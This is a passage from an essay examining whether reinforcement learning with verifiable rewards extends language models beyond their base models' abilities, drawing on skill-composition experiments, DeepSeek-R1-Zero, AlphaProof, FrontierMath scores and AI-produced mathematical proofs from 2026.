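### Which combinations come first

Nested functions form a chain, but many solutions branch. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with Countdown, where every solution is an arithmetic expression with a definite structure. They distinguish solving longer problems from using a new structure at a familiar length. Most of the other experiments mix the two.

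Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. In another run, they removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including its four-number extensions. The model still learned to use those patterns, first the short one and then the longer ones. Before training, it could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget, so it mostly learned when to use them.

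Some structures were consistently harder. A balanced expression such as (A + B) × (C − D) splits into two small tasks, and the models learned these first. The hardest had most of the work on the right. An example is making 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3:

$$\frac{8}{3-\frac{8}{3}}=24$$

When the smallest model used a four-number pattern whose last operation is a division, it was right 88% of the time for balanced patterns, 77% when most of the calculation was on the left and 61% when it was on the right. In a pattern with most of the calculation on the right, a model writing from left to right has to commit to the division before it has written the expression that makes the division useful. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%, so the difference shrinks with size. The sibling task is difficult in a similar way, because a model also has to settle on something before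 writing it. But when Park and colleagues trained a model on written solutions instead, it learned the patterns in a different order, so the task alone doesn't determine which patterns are hard.

The study also examined Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes formal proofs. In its fine-tuning data, 35% of the proofs that split into two subtasks had most of the work in the second subtask. In the proofs the model wrote for the same theorems after reinforcement learning, the share was 29%. The checkpoint from before reinforcement learning wasn't available, so fine-tuning itself may have caused part of the change.

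### From toy tasks to large models

A single clear success with invented functions or a small grammar is enough to refute the claim that RLVR can only repeat the base model's solutions. But RLVR doesn't always teach a model to combine skills it already has, and Qu's Qwen models are a clear example of this failure.

Toy tasks can't show how often either happens in a large model. Nobody has a list of the skills that a competition problem requires, and mathematicians can divide the same proof into parts in several ways. A large model's training data includes so many worked solutions that it probably contains examples combining most common skills. The two-part examples that mattered in *Select and Improve* may therefore rarely be missing, though they could be for rare skills or for skills from fields that people seldom connect. The toy problems also state which operations to perform, or allow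 only a few, whereas much of the difficulty in research is finding which known ideas are relevant.

*Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to ordinary practice by joining existing mathematics problems so that a model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. Training on short combinations therefore helps with longer ones in real mathematics too. But the models trained on the original problems already solved many of the longer chains on a single attempt, so these gains show better reliability, not an ability to solve problems that were previously out of reach.

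## What the strongest systems show

If exploration can take a model beyond what its training text teaches, the effect should be clearest in the systems trained with the most computation. In 2026 such systems proved theorems that no person had proved. Their developers published little about the training, so the best-documented evidence comes from two earlier systems, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof.

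### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had only been pretrained. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the reward followed fixed rules, with one part for a correct answer and the other for putting the reasoning inside the required tags.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, or to 77.9% in the version later published in Nature. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches. In the best-known example, it stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and began rechecking its work from the start. DeepSeek's researchers stressed that nobody had taught it to do this.

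In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it already produced such moments of self-correction before any reinforcement learning. On their evidence, training made an existing behaviour more common. The gain in accuracy is still real, but the "aha moment" is poor evidence of a new ability.

The base model may have learned the habit from text written by other reasoning models. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although they had not added such text deliberately.

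The rise in pass@1 shows that R1-Zero exceeded the base model's usual output, but we can't tell from it whether R1-Zero exceeded everything the base model could produce. Suppose the base model solved each of the 30 AIME problems 15.6% of the time. With 64 attempts it would solve practically all of them, and RLVR would only have made it more reliable. If it instead always solved five problems and never solved the other 25, its average would be almost the same, and a rise to 71% would mean about 16 newly solvable problems. The base model was probably somewhere between these two cases.

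R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built the finished model, R1, in more stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning. Next it fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers, and ran reinforcement learning again with some rewards based on human preferences. R1's scores therefore come from both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning.

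### AlphaProof

AlphaProof writes formal proofs in Lean, a programming language. At each point, Lean displays what remains to be proved, and the model proposes a next step. Lean either rejects the step or updates the list of what remains, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. A search explores several possible steps, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes the design as inspired by AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to other games.

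To get enough problems, Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. One problem could yield many statements because the model could translate it in different ways, some of them wrong. A mistranslated statement was still a usable exercise if AlphaProof could prove or disprove it. The translations contained no proofs, so AlphaProof had to find them itself.

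For the hardest problems, the researchers continued training AlphaProof during the test. It generated many variants of the problem, such as special cases, and ran reinforcement learning on them while still attempting the original. This didn't require a known solution, because Lean can check a proof using only the problem's statement. Like the smaller star networks in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, easier variants produce successes that training can reinforce.

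Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) reports the two systems' results on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total.

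The system didn't find these proofs by luck or retrieve stored answers. But three days of training on variants also gave it three more days to search, so the olympiad result alone doesn't show how much the changes to the model's parameters contributed. The result also doesn't show a system exceeding what humans have written, because the problem setters already had solutions.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

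FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. Tier 4 contains the hardest. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. The later scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

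| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% |

GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on FrontierMath suggest that it was not trained on the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept back the other 20. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those kept back. Training on the solutions would have made it score higher on the problems OpenAI could see.

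The rise is far too large to come from formatting or luck. But the models in the table may differ in size, pretraining data, reinforcement learning and the length of their reasoning, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The problems in this test, like the olympiad problems, also had known answers. To see whether models can go beyond human knowledge, we need problems nobody had solved.

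### A faster Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform converts n samples of a signal into the strengths of its n frequencies. Calculating it directly takes about n² operations. In 1965, Cooley and Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes on the order of n log n, and nobody has improved on that growth rate since.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that is faster than the fast Fourier transform. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its running time as about n(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a billion samples, ignoring constant factors, this saves roughly one operation in three trillion. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) says the new algorithm is faster only in a very theoretical sense.

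Seven weeks later, OpenAI determined how far the improvement can go in the standard theoretical model, where a computation is a circuit and each gate forms a weighted sum of two values already available. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum number of operations is n√(log n), up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. For a billion samples, the base-2 logarithm is about 30 and its square root about 5.5, so the difference is no longer negligible, although constant factors could still make the new circuits slower in practice. The proof comes with a Lean formalisation, which one outsider has rebuilt and rechecked.

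This exceeds what humans had written. A new upper bound requires a method nobody had published, and the lower bound requires an argument that covers every possible circuit.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

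$$f(x)=0.1+0.5x_4+0.2x_1x_2+0.1x_3$$

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes it by 0.1, for an influence of 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The same goes for x₂.

The conjecture was that if a polynomial of degree d varies by a reasonable amount, some bit must have an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d, however many bits there are. PSI's system proved it with a power of about 6.

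Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why this matters. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, substitute its value, and repeat until the polynomial is almost constant, which reveals the answer. The theorem guarantees that this takes few enough steps that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

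PSI's researchers ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model in a research system they had built. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Human experts have also gone through the proof and written an exposition. Aaronson doesn't know how much of the success was due to PSI's system and how much to the model. The proof went beyond what people had written, but he thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years.

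### How new the ideas were

A result can be new even if most of its ideas are old. PSI acknowledges that the Aaronson–Ambainis proof uses earlier work by several mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. This reliance on earlier work is clearer in the year's most famous result, OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, with part of an idealised fluid becoming infinitely fast.

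Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had layered infinitely many well-behaved solutions to build one that breaks down. Their construction needed an external force on the fluid that wasn't smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. The AI agents found a way to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

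Developers can also present an old idea as new without realising it. In *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a mathematician complains that the idea OpenAI presented as the first innovation of one of its papers had already appeared prominently in a 2016 paper. The mathematician says OpenAI did not cite that paper, although its models had surely trained on it.

Other proofs seem more original. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards that proof for many years. In messages that Aaronson published, she wrote that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", unlike those specialists normally use. This was her first reaction, on the day of the release, when almost nobody had understood any of the proofs.

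Some results also contradicted what most experts believed. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and OpenAI proved in November that ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had been extremely confident for decades that it was 2. A model that only repeated the most common opinion in its training text would also have answered 2. These systems can therefore avoid popular mistakes that next-token prediction trains them to copy. This could be because reinforcement learning changed which claims they treat as true, or because they work through a long argument and check it before answering.

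Even if every idea in these proofs came from the literature, the combinations would still be new. That would fit the experiments in which RLVR taught models to combine skills they already had, but it wouldn't show that reinforcement learning made these combinations possible.

### Other explanations for the results

The developers disclose something about the computation and the human contribution behind each result:

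| Result | Computation | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August 2026 | About $2,000 of tokens to find the solutions | People prepared the papers with the model |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | The approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa |
| October 2026 release | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, on average | Usually a single prompt |
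| Aaronson–Ambainis, November 2026 | PSI's research system, into a third day | Earlier ideas from several mathematicians |

The August figures come from OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The information about computation in October comes from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and the information about the use of single prompts comes from Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

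Large teams of agents could account for much of the Navier–Stokes result. The agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, and exchanged almost five million messages. Quanta Magazine reports an estimated cost of several million dollars. But most of the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, so finding a new theorem doesn't require a team.

A system does not have to be built for mathematics to produce new mathematical results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, this was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no program for searching through proof strategies.

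The published theorems are successes selected from a much larger search. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the successes into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9%, which is a very high rate for famous open problems.

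This leaves scale, pretraining data, reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which are harder to separate. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team credited its 2025 mathematical olympiad result to the combination of reinforcement learning and extra computation when answering. R1-Zero learned to write long answers because longer reasoning earned more reward, so at least part of the benefit of long reasoning comes from reinforcement learning. Some may also come from pretraining, since Zhang and colleagues made a base model more accurate just by starting its answers with "Alright".

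### The missing comparison with the base model

The most direct evidence would be a comparison between one of these systems and its base model. OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and several Claude models, but not with Astra before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of the October results and PSI's account of its proof don't describe how the models were trained. Yue and colleagues' preliminary test of Magistral Medium is the closest to such a comparison, but that model is far weaker than the ones that proved these theorems.

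A laboratory could run the comparison on its own theorems. It would give the base model the same problems, tools and token limits, add a few worked examples to show the form of an answer, and sample many attempts at each problem. Lean would reject every proof with a gap, so lucky answers wouldn't count. If the base model needed 1,000 attempts to reach a typical October result, and each attempt took three hours, as the trained model's did, the total would be about 3,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI's spending on Navier–Stokes suggests that it could afford this for at least some theorems.

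If the base model found the Fourier algorithm in a few hundred attempts, RLVR had mainly made a rare success common. If it failed in many thousands of attempts while the trained model usually succeeded, that would be strong evidence that RLVR had extended what the model could do. The result would be easiest to interpret for a base model pretrained only on human text. A base model from 2026 may have read a lot of text written by earlier models trained with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek-V3-Base apparently had. Next-token prediction on that text would teach the new model some of what reinforcement learning had discovered, and those discoveries would then be counted as things the base model already knew.
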